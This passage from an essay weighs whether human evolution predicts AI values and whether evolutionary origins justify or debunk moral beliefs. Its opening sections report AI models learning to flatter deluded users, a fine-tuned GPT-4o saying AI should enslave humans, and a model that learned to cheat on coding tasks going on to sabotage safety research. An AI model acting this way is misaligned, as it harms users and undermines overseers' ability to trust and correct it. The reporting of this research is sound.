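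In the discussion *Inner alignment failure is the only process in the known universe*, one participant imagines swapping a child's innate reactions to spiders and small furry animals. The child might grow up wanting a galaxy full of spiders, but could probably agree with an ordinary person to share the galaxy. On this view, a small change in innate rewards would not ruin human values.

Another participant was less hopeful. Learning from reward produced human values without anyone aiming at them, so a different learner with different rewards would presumably end up with some values too. But he didn't expect those values to match human ones, and people might not like them.

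Most children come to care about other people, but a few grow into adults who care very little, sometimes despite having loving parents and kind siblings. Innate drives probably account for some of the difference. Nobody yet knows what these drives are, and Byrnes's account of sympathy and approval is still largely speculative. Developers therefore couldn't copy the drives into an AI with any confidence, and a good upbringing might have little effect on an AI that lacks them.

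One advantage developers have over parents is that they choose the rewards. Human brains sometimes reward bullying and cheating, and parents can't switch that off. This is why *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* compares training to dog breeding. Breeders kept the animals that behaved well around people, and many modern breeds rarely attack anyone unprovoked.

But breeders and developers can select only for what they can observe. According to *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a third supplement to the book, training often rewarded AI models for flattering users, and the models learned to flatter even people who were losing touch with reality. Helping people and getting them to say they had been helped usually earned the same reward, as doors and red things did in the maze.

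*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) also predicts that AI will flatter people, but argues that we need not worry about AI wanting to enslave or exterminate us. Its reason is that natural selection made organisms selfish and eager to control their rivals, whereas developers select AI for pleasing its users. This contrast is too simple, because selection also produced friendship and parental love. An AI with no innate desire for power might still seek it as a means to something else, as a shy doctor might run for office to get a hospital built.

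### What experiments on AI can add

A pseudonymous critic argued in January 2026 that it was time to drop the analogy altogether. The critic reasoned that someone who knew nothing about a war might estimate its casualties from the average of past wars, but that average would hardly matter once they had even poor information about the war itself. The critic thought evolution may have been a reasonable guide to AI in 2005, when there was little else to go on, but that researchers can now train systems and see what they do. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, similarly complain that Yudkowsky and Soares offer an analogy instead of evidence.

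The critic accepts that selecting for one thing can produce something that pursues another. That claim doesn't depend on evolution. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, paraphrases the book's argument as a claim about any kind of training, which is that knowing how a mind was selected or trained tells you little about what it will want in other circumstances. A more cautious version is that many different internal rules can earn the same score in training, so a good score doesn't show which rule a system has learned or what it will do when conditions change. This is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show that the system will behave badly, and researchers have to test the system to find out how it will behave.

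In 2025 Jan Betley and his colleagues gave GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers to about a fifth of a set of questions unrelated to code, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. The training did not have this effect when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model seems to have learned from what the code implied about its author, and not just from the code itself.

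Later that year, researchers at Anthropic found that a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also became more likely to sabotage safety research. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable largely prevented this, even though it kept cheating. Either result would have been very hard to predict from human evolution or human learning, since programmers who start cutting corners at work don't usually become malicious in other ways.

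Such experiments are better evidence about AI than any argument from human contraception, but they have a limit too. Yudkowsky and Soares worry most about an AI that could actually take control, and nobody can safely give an AI that opportunity to see what it does. An AI that would take control if it could may behave well in experiments where it can't.

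## Whether an evolved motive is thereby justified

Some people find it reassuring that love has an evolutionary explanation. They reason roughly like this:

1. Love and cooperation spread because they helped people's ancestors to survive and reproduce.
2. So love and cooperation are good.

The conclusion is surely true, but it doesn't follow from the first line, which describes the past and contains nothing about what is good. The argument needs another premise, such as "whatever helped people's ancestors to survive and reproduce is good", and that premise is much harder to believe than the conclusion.

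### Hume and Moore

The 18th-century philosopher David Hume noticed that writers on morality would describe what *is* the case and then suddenly move to what people *ought* to do. He asked them to explain the step. A valid deduction of a moral conclusion needs at least one moral premise. Sober illustrates this in *Philosophy of Biology* with an example about torture. "Torturing people for fun causes great suffering" does not imply that torturing people for fun is wrong. The conclusion follows if we add the premise that causing great suffering is wrong.

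This point about logic doesn't show that no moral claim is true. As Sober notes, scientists can't deduce claims about unobservable things from their observations either, and that is no reason to think those claims false. Hume himself thought human nature was relevant to ethics. He was criticizing philosophers who claimed to reach moral conclusions by reason alone, whereas he thought the moral premise came from people's feelings.

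The extra premise would be true by definition if "good" just meant "helpful for survival". Showing that love helped people survive would then show that it was good. The philosopher G. E. Moore argued against definitions of this kind in *Principia Ethica* (1903). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore’s Moral Philosophy* explains, if "good" meant "pleasure", then "pleasure is good" would mean the same as "pleasure is pleasure". But people who say that pleasure is good are making a claim that others can sensibly doubt. "This helps people survive, but is it good?" is an open question too, so "good" can't mean "helpful for survival".

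In *Naturalistic Ethics*, a chapter of that book, Moore makes the same point about health. If "healthy" means "normal", then Shakespeare's genius was unhealthy, because it was extremely abnormal, but it doesn't follow that his genius was bad. Moore agreed that health is good, but he thought a definition couldn't establish it.

Moore called the mistake he was attacking "the naturalistic fallacy", and many writers now use the name for Hume's point as well. But Hume's point shows that the argument for love lacks a premise, while Moore's point about the meaning of "good" is meant to stop anyone from supplying that premise by definition.

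Moore's argument is the more disputed of the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some philosophers still build on it while others dismiss it as "crudely fallacious". A common objection is that people could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, even though it was. Goodness might likewise be some natural property, even if the word "good" doesn't mean that. But chemists needed a lot of evidence to show what water was. Anyone who thinks that goodness is whatever helped our ancestors survive needs evidence too, and the fact that love evolved isn't enough.

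### The same argument for hostility to outsiders

We can test the missing premise by applying it to something less attractive than love. Male lions that take over a pride tend to kill cubs that aren't theirs, and this is probably an adaptation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if men had a similar tendency for similar reasons, that would be no argument for acting on it.

Hostility to outsiders is a more realistic human example. Some models of cooperation favour generosity within a group and meanness towards other groups, and the biologist E. O. Wilson suggested that xenophobia evolved by natural selection. Sober replies that people are only sometimes xenophobic, so it isn't clear exactly what Wilson was explaining. But suppose that Wilson was right. Then anyone who accepts the premise has to accept this argument:

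1. Hostility to outsiders spread because it helped people's ancestors to survive and reproduce.
2. Whatever helped people's ancestors to survive and reproduce is good.
3. So hostility to outsiders is good.

People who reject the conclusion have to give up the second line, and they can no longer use it to defend love.

Defenders of the argument could replace its premise with a narrower one, that evolved motives are good when they lead people to help others. This covers love and leaves out hatred, but it makes helping others the justification, so whether the motive evolved no longer matters. If biologists discovered that romantic love was a by-product of parental bonding, it would lose its justification under the original argument, although it would be just as good for the couples who felt it.

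The Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer thought that evolution was heading towards richer lives and peaceful, cooperative societies, and that its direction therefore showed people how to live. But natural selection has no such direction. Even if it did, people could still ask whether they ought to follow it.

The argument from nature is no better when its conclusion is right. Wilson pointed out that homosexual behaviour occurs in other animals and is therefore natural. Sober agrees that there is nothing wrong with homosexuality but thinks this is a bad reason for saying so, because many natural traits are objectionable. The argument would also make the rights of gay people depend on what zoologists happened to find.

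### Building ethics on evolved motives

*Who's Afraid of the Naturalistic Fallacy?* (Curry, 2006) is one of the best defences of a link between evolution and ethics. Oliver Curry, who helped to develop the theory of morality as cooperation, identifies eight mistakes that writers have called the naturalistic fallacy, and argues that none of them applies to an ethics based on Hume's ideas.

Curry starts from Hume's view that values come from desires. If you want to get to Grand Central Station, and the Number 4 train goes there, you ought to take the Number 4 train. In the same way, if you want to punish cheats, and Derek cheated, you ought to punish Derek. Evolution explains why people have desires like the desire to punish cheats. Selection gave them motives for cooperation, such as family affection and sympathy, and on this theory moral values are the goals of those motives.

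The theory doesn't break Hume's rule, because a desire supplies the missing premise. It also doesn't assume that everything natural is good. In *Morality as Natural History*, Curry (2004) contrasts it with the Aristotelian view that a good life consists of developing all one's natural faculties. The Aristotelian view does need that assumption, whereas Curry claims only that good goals "happen to be natural".

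Curry is less convincing on Moore. He thinks Moore agreed with Hume that goodness exists in people's minds, not in the world outside them. But in *Naturalistic Ethics* Moore writes that calling goodness a feeling commits the naturalistic fallacy, because people can always ask whether the feeling itself is good. They can also ask whether the goals of evolved motives are good.

Curry replies that justification has to stop somewhere. In an example of Hume's, a man exercises to stay healthy and wants to be healthy because sickness is painful, but he can't give any reason why he hates pain. Curry thinks that asking whether our basic moral values are really good is like asking whether sugar is really sweet. Sweetness depends on human taste, so if people find sugar sweet, there is nothing more to discover.

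The comparison with sugar is imperfect. If sugar came to taste bitter to everyone, it would be bitter, but most of us would say that cruelty would still be wrong even if everyone came to enjoy it. Curry could answer that we say this because of the feelings we have now, and he may be right.

Curry's theory still relies on a value judgement. People have evolved motives for many things, and Curry counts as moral only those that promote "the common good". That phrase leaves open whose good counts, and Hume's own phrases ranged from "the public good" to "the good of mankind". A successful Turkana cattle raid may benefit the raiders' community, but it harms the Samburu. Biology can't settle whether the Samburu should count. If Curry answers that he is only describing what morality is, then a young raider can't use the theory to decide whether to follow his moral motives or his other ones.

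Some philosophers start instead from what people need. The Bucharest trial found that young children do better in families than in institutions, which matters to anyone deciding what to do with an orphanage. The argument for foster care also needs a moral premise, that adults should give children what they need to do well, but hardly anyone would reject it. Evolution adds little to this argument, because the trial would be just as good a reason to find foster families if nobody knew how attachment evolved.

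The philosopher David Copp applies a similar idea to whole societies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he bases moral truths on the rules that would enable a society to meet its basic needs, including peaceful relations with other societies. That last need would probably count against cattle raids. His evaluative premise is that morality is about meeting those basic needs. Someone might reject this premise if they thought a society could meet all its needs while treating a few members terribly.

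### Is love only a survival mechanism?

Other people find the evolutionary explanation depressing. They think that if love exists because it helped genes spread, it is only a survival mechanism, and a father who believes he loves his daughter for her own sake is fooling himself.

The worry comes from confusing the cause of a feeling with its object and with the person's reasons. The causes of the father's love include natural selection, hormones and hundreds of bedtime stories. Its object is his daughter. If someone asks why he is saving for her education, he might say that she wants to be a vet and would be good at it. He isn't saving to spread his genes, even though selection is part of why he is capable of caring.

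A father can learn a great deal about what caused his love for his daughter without losing any of his reasons for it. She will still want to be a vet, for example. Even if he discovered that the hospital had swapped two babies and she was not his biological child, most of his reasons would remain. Some fathers who care about having biological descendants might feel differently.

Suppose a woman learns that oxytocin helped her husband bond with her. That gives her no reason to doubt his love. If she learned that her father had paid him to marry her, she would have good reason to doubt it, because he may have married her for the money. He didn't marry her for the oxytocin, which is another problem with calling love "chemical bribery", since a bribe works by giving someone a reason to act.

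The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that parents may believe they have special duties to their children partly because of evolved feelings and partly because they see good reasons for such duties. A baby crying at 3 a.m. needs someone and depends on its parents, which gives them a reason to get up even when they feel no tenderness.

Where an idea came from doesn't usually settle whether it is right. Sober retells the story of the chemist Kekulé, who thought of benzene's ring structure after imagining two snakes forming a circle. The snakes were evidence neither for nor against the ring, but he was able to test the idea by experiment. Sober adds that a belief's origin can be a reason to doubt it if its cause had nothing to do with whether it was true. This could apply to some of what lovers believe, because people in love tend to idealise each other. A man who has just fallen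 in love should be cautious about his belief that his girlfriend is the funniest person in London. But his love for her isn't a belief, so it can't be mistaken in the same way.

### Unmasking morality and defending it at once

Michael Ruse (2009), a philosopher of biology, argues in *The Biological Sciences Can Act as a Ground for Ethics* that evolution shows moral rules have no authority beyond human psychology, and that believing they do is an illusion that helps people cooperate. Whether or not evolution supports this scepticism, anyone who accepts it can't also use evolution to show that particular moral rules are correct, as Sober (1998) points out in *Evolution and ethics*.

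Wilson once argued that people ought not to endanger the human gene pool, because everyone's genes came from it and will return to it. Later he and Ruse wrote that ethics is "an illusion put in place by natural selection". If it is, then the duty to protect the gene pool is an illusion too. Wilson may have changed his mind. Ruse avoids the inconsistency by giving up the attempt to justify ethics.

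Someone can consistently use evolution to cast doubt on one moral belief while defending another, as long as the defence rests on something other than evolution. For example, they can suspect that their dislike of foreigners is a relic of ancient conflicts and still think that cruelty is wrong because of what suffering is like.

### What evolutionary facts are useful for

Moore accepted in *Naturalistic Ethics* that nature limits what is possible and that practical ethics must take account of these limits. Facts about evolution can also help people estimate how much a moral rule would demand. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates proposes to abolish families among the rulers of his ideal city because, as Curry explains, loyalty to relatives could ruin the plan for the city. If parental love is an adaptation, such a rule would probably cause a lot of misery and need constant enforcement. That is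 a strong objection to the rule for anyone who thinks misery and coercion are bad.

Claims that a reform is impossible deserve more suspicion. In a passage Ruse quotes, the philosopher Richard Rorty imagines neurobiologists announcing that human brains could not adopt a proposed new moral code. Rorty says the natural reply would be "let's try adopting it and see what happens". Ruse thinks biology can contribute more than Rorty allows. But Rorty's advice seems sensible when a trial would do little harm, since it is hard to tell in advance how far people can change.

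Evolutionary facts can also help people notice where their intuitions may be partial. Ruse imagines that the money needed to feed one North American child could feed ten African children. He also discusses Mrs Jellyby in Dickens's *Bleak House*, who neglects her own children while she organises a project in Africa. Hamilton's rule helps explain why most readers side with the children, but it doesn't show that they are right. A better reason to side with the children is that they depend on her in particular. That is a reason to feed and comfort them, but a much weaker reason to buy them a second pair of skis while other children go hungry. People who know that selection favoured partiality can check which of their preferences have a reason behind them.

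An intuition that once worked well may also work badly now. Curry's example is property. John Locke thought people had a right to what they produced by their own work, but only as much as they could use before it spoiled. This limited inequality until people invented money, which does not spoil. An evolved respect for possession that once helped people avoid fights may therefore now protect enormous fortunes. Whether that is a problem depends on how much inequality matters and on what else property rights achieve.

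People can even agree about human nature and recommend opposite policies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Buchanan and Powell's distinction between "evoconservatives" and "evoliberals", who both think evolution has made people too tribal to care equally about everyone. Evoconservatives conclude that reformers should stop trying to make people care equally. Evoliberals care so much about the goal that they would consider using biotechnology to change human nature. Buchanan and Powell think both groups are wrong about the biology. They think people are tribal mainly when they feel threatened, and would rather create conditions in which outsiders don't seem threatening.

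## Whether evolutionary origins undermine moral beliefs

Nobody can deduce what is good from the history of human motives alone, but that history might give people reason to doubt their moral beliefs.

The philosopher Richard Joyce uses an imaginary pill to explain how a belief's origin can undermine it. Suppose you believe that Napoleon lost the Battle of Waterloo, and then discover that someone once slipped you a pill that makes people believe this. Napoleon may still have lost, but you should stop trusting your belief until you have looked it up, because the pill would have given it to you whoever had won.

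Philosophers call such evidence an undercutting defeater, because it takes away a belief's support. A rebutting defeater would be evidence that the belief is false, such as a letter from a British general admitting defeat.

In evolutionary debunking arguments, natural selection is like a pill that makes people believe something about history whether or not it is true. Suppose selection would have led parents to believe that they ought to look after their children whether or not they ought to. Parents who learn this seem to be in the same position as someone who learns that they took the pill. The person who took the pill can check a history book, and much of the dispute is about whether people have any similar way to check their moral beliefs.

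### Street's dilemma

Sharon Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, made the best-known argument of this kind. Her target is realism about values in general, which includes moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true independently of anyone's attitudes. A moral realist thinks slavery would be wrong even if everyone approved of it after careful thought. Street argues roughly as follows:

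1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value.
2. If realism is true, either this influence had nothing to do with the truth about values, or selection favoured people who could recognise that truth.
3. If it had nothing to do with the truth, people's values could be mostly right only by an extraordinary coincidence.
4. The idea that selection favoured people who could recognise the truth is a poor scientific explanation.
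5. So realism has no good account of how evolution and the truth about values are related.

Street supports the first premise by pointing out that people in most cultures think they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that a kindness is a reason to be kind in return, while hardly anyone thinks it is a reason to do someone harm. She argues that selection shaped such judgements indirectly. It gave our ancestors simpler tendencies, such as feeling that a threat to an infant calls for a response, and these influenced the judgements that people later put into words. If humans had evolved more like lions, men might often feel that they should kill other men's children. Street admits that the details are speculative.

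The third premise is that if selection pushed people's values in directions unrelated to the truth, it would be luck if those values turned out to be true. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides decide the course. A realist can reply that people have also guided their values by thinking hard about them. Street answers, much as McKay does, that people can correct their values only by relying on other values that selection also shaped.

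The fourth premise concerns Derek Parfit's more hopeful suggestion that selection favoured humans for their ability to respond to reasons, as it favoured cheetahs for their speed. For some beliefs, it is clear why the truth would matter to selection. Running from a tiger saves your life only if there is a tiger. But suppose mothers who think they ought to feed their babies raise three children on average, and mothers who don't think so raise one. The difference comes from the feeding, and it would be the same if there were no truth about what mothers ought to do.

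Street's own explanation is that certain judgements spread because they led to useful behaviour. This also applies to judgements that many people now reject. For example, people tend to think outsiders deserve less, and selection could have favoured that tendency too. A realist who thinks the tendency is mistaken can't say our ancestors had it because they recognised a truth.

Artiga (2015) argues in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* that the main objections to Parfit's kind of explanation fail. Many other realists have looked for a different reply.

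### If values depend on attitudes

Street concludes that what is valuable depends on the attitudes of those who value things. She gives constructivism as an example, though she does not defend it in that paper. On the version she describes, a person has a reason to do something if they would still think so after adjusting all their value judgements until they fitted together, a state philosophers call reflective equilibrium. On this view there is no coincidence to explain, because what people have reason to do depends on their first values, which selection helped to give them.

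Constructivists can still say that people make mistakes. On their view, a man who thinks foreigners deserve less is wrong if that belief would not survive comparison with the rest of his values. The drawback is that he isn't wrong if the belief would survive, even though most of us would want to say that he is.

Pain is a hard case for Street, since agony seems bad whatever anyone thinks about it. She imagines a patient who takes a drug and comes to enjoy the sensation in his broken leg. It would be odd to insist that the sensation still gives him a reason to stop it. So if the same sensation is bad for other people, that is partly because they dislike it, and dislike is an attitude. A realist can accept this. Perhaps pain requires a raw dislike that many animals can feel, but a creature with that dislike has a reason to avoid pain whatever anyone believes.

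### Joyce's version

Joyce's argument concerns the capacity to make moral judgements, whatever their content. Levy and Levy (2020), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science*, describe his hypothesis that selection favoured a moral sense because it acts as a "motivational bulwark" against weakness of will. Cooperation is beneficial in the long run, but cheating often brings immediate gains, so people who merely knew their long-term interests would often give in to temptation. Someone who sees helping as a duty is less likely to give in. This explanation does not require any duties to exist, so Joyce concludes that moral beliefs are unjustified. Street instead wants to save them by giving up realism.

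The Humanist's *Does Evolution Undercut Moral Knowledge?*, a philosopher's summary of a doctoral dissertation, argues that Joyce's version is harder for a realist to answer than Street's. A realist can answer Street by looking for moral beliefs that selection didn't shape. But if selection produced the idea of duty itself because that idea made people cooperate, every belief about duties depends on something selection produced.

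The argument that evolution undermines moral beliefs may cast doubt on mathematical beliefs too, yet FitzPatrick's example of prime numbers suggests that minds shaped for other purposes can still discover truths. A debunker would answer that mathematicians can check each other's proofs, but nobody has an equally good way to check claims about duty.

Joyce thinks people could go on talking about right and wrong as a useful fiction. The dissertation's author doubts this would work, because moral ideas guide behaviour only if people more or less believe them. A father who is only pretending he has a duty to get up at 3 a.m. may well stay in bed. The author recommends keeping moral beliefs even if evolution undermines them, partly because giving them up could lead people to do serious wrong if moral realism is true.

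### Can realists assume that survival is good?

One popular reply to Street accepts that selection did not favour moral beliefs for being true. It tries to explain the match between those beliefs and the truth by a third factor that is connected to both. In David Enoch's version, the third factor is survival:

1. Survival is at least somewhat good.
2. Selection favoured attitudes that helped people's ancestors to survive.
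3. So those attitudes tend to favour something good.

Vavova's *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision* describes other versions. Skarsaune's starts from the badness of pain, and Wielenberg's from the claim that creatures like us have rights. None of them requires that our ancestors recognised any moral truths.

Even if Enoch's first line is true, it supports only some evolved attitudes. Cattle raids, for example, can help the raiders survive, and people need other moral beliefs to see what is wrong with raiding.

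The usual objection is that the first line assumes what is in question, since selection would have led people to think survival is good whether or not it is. Vavova compares the reply to telling an optometrist who doubts your colour vision that you can't be colour-blind because a chair is blue and looks blue to you. Koon (2024), in *Recalibrating Evolutionary Debunking*, compares it to an astrologer reading in the stars that her horoscopes are reliable.

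The comparison with astrology is a little unfair, because horoscopes make predictions that fail, and nobody has shown that the belief that survival is good fails in that way. But it is hard to say what such a failure would look like, which a debunker will see as part of the problem with the belief.

### Does the argument spread to every belief?

Vavova thinks debunkers ask for something nobody could provide. In an earlier paper, *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, she considers two rules that might imply people should give up a belief because of its origin.

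The first rule is to give up any belief that you have no independent reason to think true. This would rule out moral beliefs, but also beliefs about tables and tigers, because people can check their sight against their hearing but can't check all their senses without relying on at least one of them. They would also have to give up the theory of evolution, which rests on observation. The argument would then be a form of scepticism about everything, and it wouldn't depend on evolution.

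The second rule is to give up a belief if you have good reason to think it mistaken. This is more sensible, but a debunker who uses it has to show that the beliefs selection favoured differ from the true ones. In Vavova's example, suspicion of people who look different may once have been adaptive, but racial discrimination is wrong, so the adaptive belief and the true one differ. Only someone who already knows that discrimination is wrong can say this. Debunkers therefore can't show that selection produced mistaken beliefs unless they allow people some moral knowledge, which people can then use to correct their other beliefs.

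Vavova claims only that evolution has given no reason to think moral beliefs are mistaken, not that her argument shows they are true. The dissertation replies to the first half of her argument by saying that we have reason to trust perception, because people who rely on it can predict events and get things done. Morality does differ from perception in this way, although people also use their senses to check whether their predictions came true.

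Koon attacks the second half, arguing that people can learn that they are bad judges of something without knowing anything about it. If aliens had implanted all our moral instincts at birth to make us obedient slaves, we should lose confidence in our moral beliefs, even though we would have no idea what the right ones were. The same would be true if the aliens had picked our instincts at random. Koon thinks evolution resembles both cases, because selection favoured moral instincts that made people cooperate, and chance helped determine which instincts they got.

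To show how much chance might matter, he discusses chimpanzees and bonobos, which share 99.6% of their genes. Chimpanzees are brutally violent, while bonobos are far more peaceful. According to the primatologist Richard Wrangham, the difference arose because chimpanzees had to compete for food with gorillas, which were absent from the bonobos' side of the Congo River. Perhaps human morality would also have been very different if a few details of our ancestors' surroundings had changed.

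Koon is right that people can lose trust in a judgement without knowing the correct answer. How much trust they should lose depends partly on how many answers were possible. If the aliens chose at random from ten moral codes, one of which was correct, ours would have a one in ten chance of being right. Street counts a huge range of possible values, including the view that an object's being purple is a reason to scream at it. Some realists reply that many of these make no sense as values, which would make a match with the truth less surprising. Hopster (2018), in *Evolutionary arguments against moral realism*, answers that realists can't just declare the range small, but must explain from their own theory why the possible values should be so close to the ones that helped our ancestors.

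Chance also seems to have shaped some values more than others. Chimpanzee and bonobo mothers both look after their young, whether or not their ancestors competed with gorillas. Wrangham's explanation is therefore a stronger reason to doubt our intuitions about fighting than our intuitions about caring for babies.

Some philosophers object that the debunking argument undermines itself, because it relies on rules about what people ought to believe, and selection may have shaped those rules too. Koon replies with the example of Eric, who forms some new moral opinions and then learns that he has taken a drug that distorts all judgements about reasons, including reasons for belief. It would be silly for Eric to keep the opinions just because he can no longer trust his reasoning for dropping them. He should suspend judgement about everything the drug affects.

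That is good advice for Eric, who can wait for the drug to wear off. A realist who reached the same conclusion about evolution would have to permanently suspend judgement about all reasons, and might reasonably suspect that a premise was false instead. Koon notes that most debunkers avoid this problem, because they don't think that rules about belief hold independently of human attitudes either.

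### How strong is the evolutionary premise?

Levy and Levy think philosophers have accepted the biology too easily, and they doubt both Street's evolutionary hypothesis and Joyce's. One of their objections to Joyce is that cooperation isn't the only thing that requires people to resist temptation. Someone who eats all the food in autumn may starve in winter. If selection produced a sense of duty to make people cooperate, it might equally have produced a sense that one ought to store food, or ought to believe the evidence that winter is coming. Joyce's argument would then undermine much more than morality, including the reasons for accepting the argument itself.

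Joyce also relies on research by the psychologist Elliot Turiel and his students, who found that American children can tell moral rules from conventions at about the age of three. If children everywhere could do this at the same age, it would suggest an evolved moral sense. But in some later studies the distinction appeared only in the late teens, and people in different countries classified acts differently. Brazilians judged some unusual private sexual acts immoral, for example, while Americans found them disgusting but merely unconventional. Such acts have little to do with cooperation, so Joyce's hypothesis doesn't explain why people would treat them as moral matters.

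These are serious problems for Joyce's hypothesis, but they do less to protect realism. If children learn morality from their parents and neighbours, we still have to explain why those adults believe what they do. They may pass on whatever rules hold a community together, whether or not the rules are true. Street says she could have built a similar dilemma on any other kind of cause.

Hopster accepts that evolution may not explain many of the moral views people now endorse, and advises debunkers to use history as well. If the best explanation of why a country came to believe in equal rights involved wars, churches and trade, but no moral truths, that belief would face much the same challenge as one produced by natural selection. A realist can answer that the history of morality also includes arguments, and that some people changed their minds because the arguments were good. To settle the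 disagreement, one would have to look at how particular beliefs spread.

Levy and Weinshtock Saadon make a more cautious argument from evolution in *Evolutionary debunking of (arguments for) moral realism*. People often support realism by saying that morality seems objective, since "cruelty is wrong" feels more like a fact than a taste. If selection explains why it feels that way, the feeling is poor evidence for realism. They don't claim that anyone's moral beliefs are mistaken, so Vavova's objection doesn't obviously apply to their argument.

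### Arguments against particular beliefs

Narrower debunking arguments aim to discredit only some moral beliefs. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, mention arguments against the belief in retribution and against the belief that humans matter more than other animals. Suppose a judge feels that a murderer should suffer even if his suffering won't deter or comfort anyone. Selection could have favoured a taste for revenge because revenge frightened off attackers. If the judge can find no other reason for the suffering, she should probably trust her feeling less.

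The judge can check a suspect moral belief against her other moral beliefs, such as the belief that suffering is bad, just as someone who took Joyce's pill can check a belief against a history book. That avoids Vavova's objection to debunking all of morality at once, but the judge needs a reason to think that selection didn't distort those other beliefs just as badly. According to *Local Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, Vavova and several other philosophers think there can be no good debunking arguments that target only some moral beliefs.

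The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick found it reasonable for people to pursue their own good and equally reasonable for them to pursue everyone's, and he could not see how to choose when the two conflicted. In 2012, Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argued that evolution helps to settle the matter. Selection easily explains why people favour themselves and their relatives, but it is unlikely to have favoured equal concern for strangers. They conclude that evolution discredits egoism and partiality but leaves impartial benevolence intact.

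### Do parents owe their own children more?

If they are right, people should doubt that parents have a basic duty to put their own children first, one that needs no further justification. But parents could still have special duties for impartial reasons. Suppose ten parents have ten children. If every parent divides their attention equally among all ten, a child's fever may go unnoticed because everyone assumes someone else is watching. Even someone who thinks all the children matter equally should want each child to have their own parent. This reasoning also applies to adopted children, and the Bucharest trial supports it.

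Duties of this kind have limits. Suppose a father can save either his drowning daughter or two children he has never met. If all three matter equally, he has a strong reason to save the two. Most people think he may save his daughter because she is his daughter, not because of the general benefits of having devoted fathers.

A debunker might argue that evolution gives a father reason to distrust his conviction that he should save his daughter. The father could reply that his conviction comes from twelve years of looking after her and from her trust in him, not from their shared genes. The debunker can answer that selection made fathers respond to such relationships because the child was usually their own. These explanations could both be true. The father and the debunker disagree about whether the relationship is also a good reason to save her, and the evolutionary explanation doesn't settle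 that.

Impartial benevolence is harder to defend against evolutionary debunking than de Lazari-Radek and Singer suggest. It requires people to care equally about everyone's good, so they need some idea of what is good for someone. The obvious candidates include staying alive and avoiding pain, and selection would have led people to value both. If evolution discredits those beliefs too, people have no idea of the good left to apply impartially.

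Selection may also explain part of impartiality. In models of reputation, people do well by applying the same standards to everyone in their group, because others prefer partners who are known to be fair. These models don't explain why people extend equal concern to all of humanity, which Singer attributes to reasoning.

A belief is also no more likely to be true because it would have been useless to our ancestors. The belief that plants matter more than people would have been useless to them, but that is no reason to accept it. Impartiality needs its own argument, and the best one is probably that nobody can find a difference between two children's pain that makes one child's pain matter less. The father could accept this and still think he has a special reason to save his daughter, because his reason was never that drowning would be worse for her.

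Dale and Saad argue that developers who choose values for AI systems should take debunking arguments seriously even if the arguments are unsound, because a capable AI might come across one and change its values. Keeping the arguments from it probably wouldn't work for long, since it could find them online or work them out itself. Training it to accept only the good ones is also risky, because an AI that learned to reject favouritism towards humans as a product of tribalism might go on to reject the belief that friends and family are especially important.
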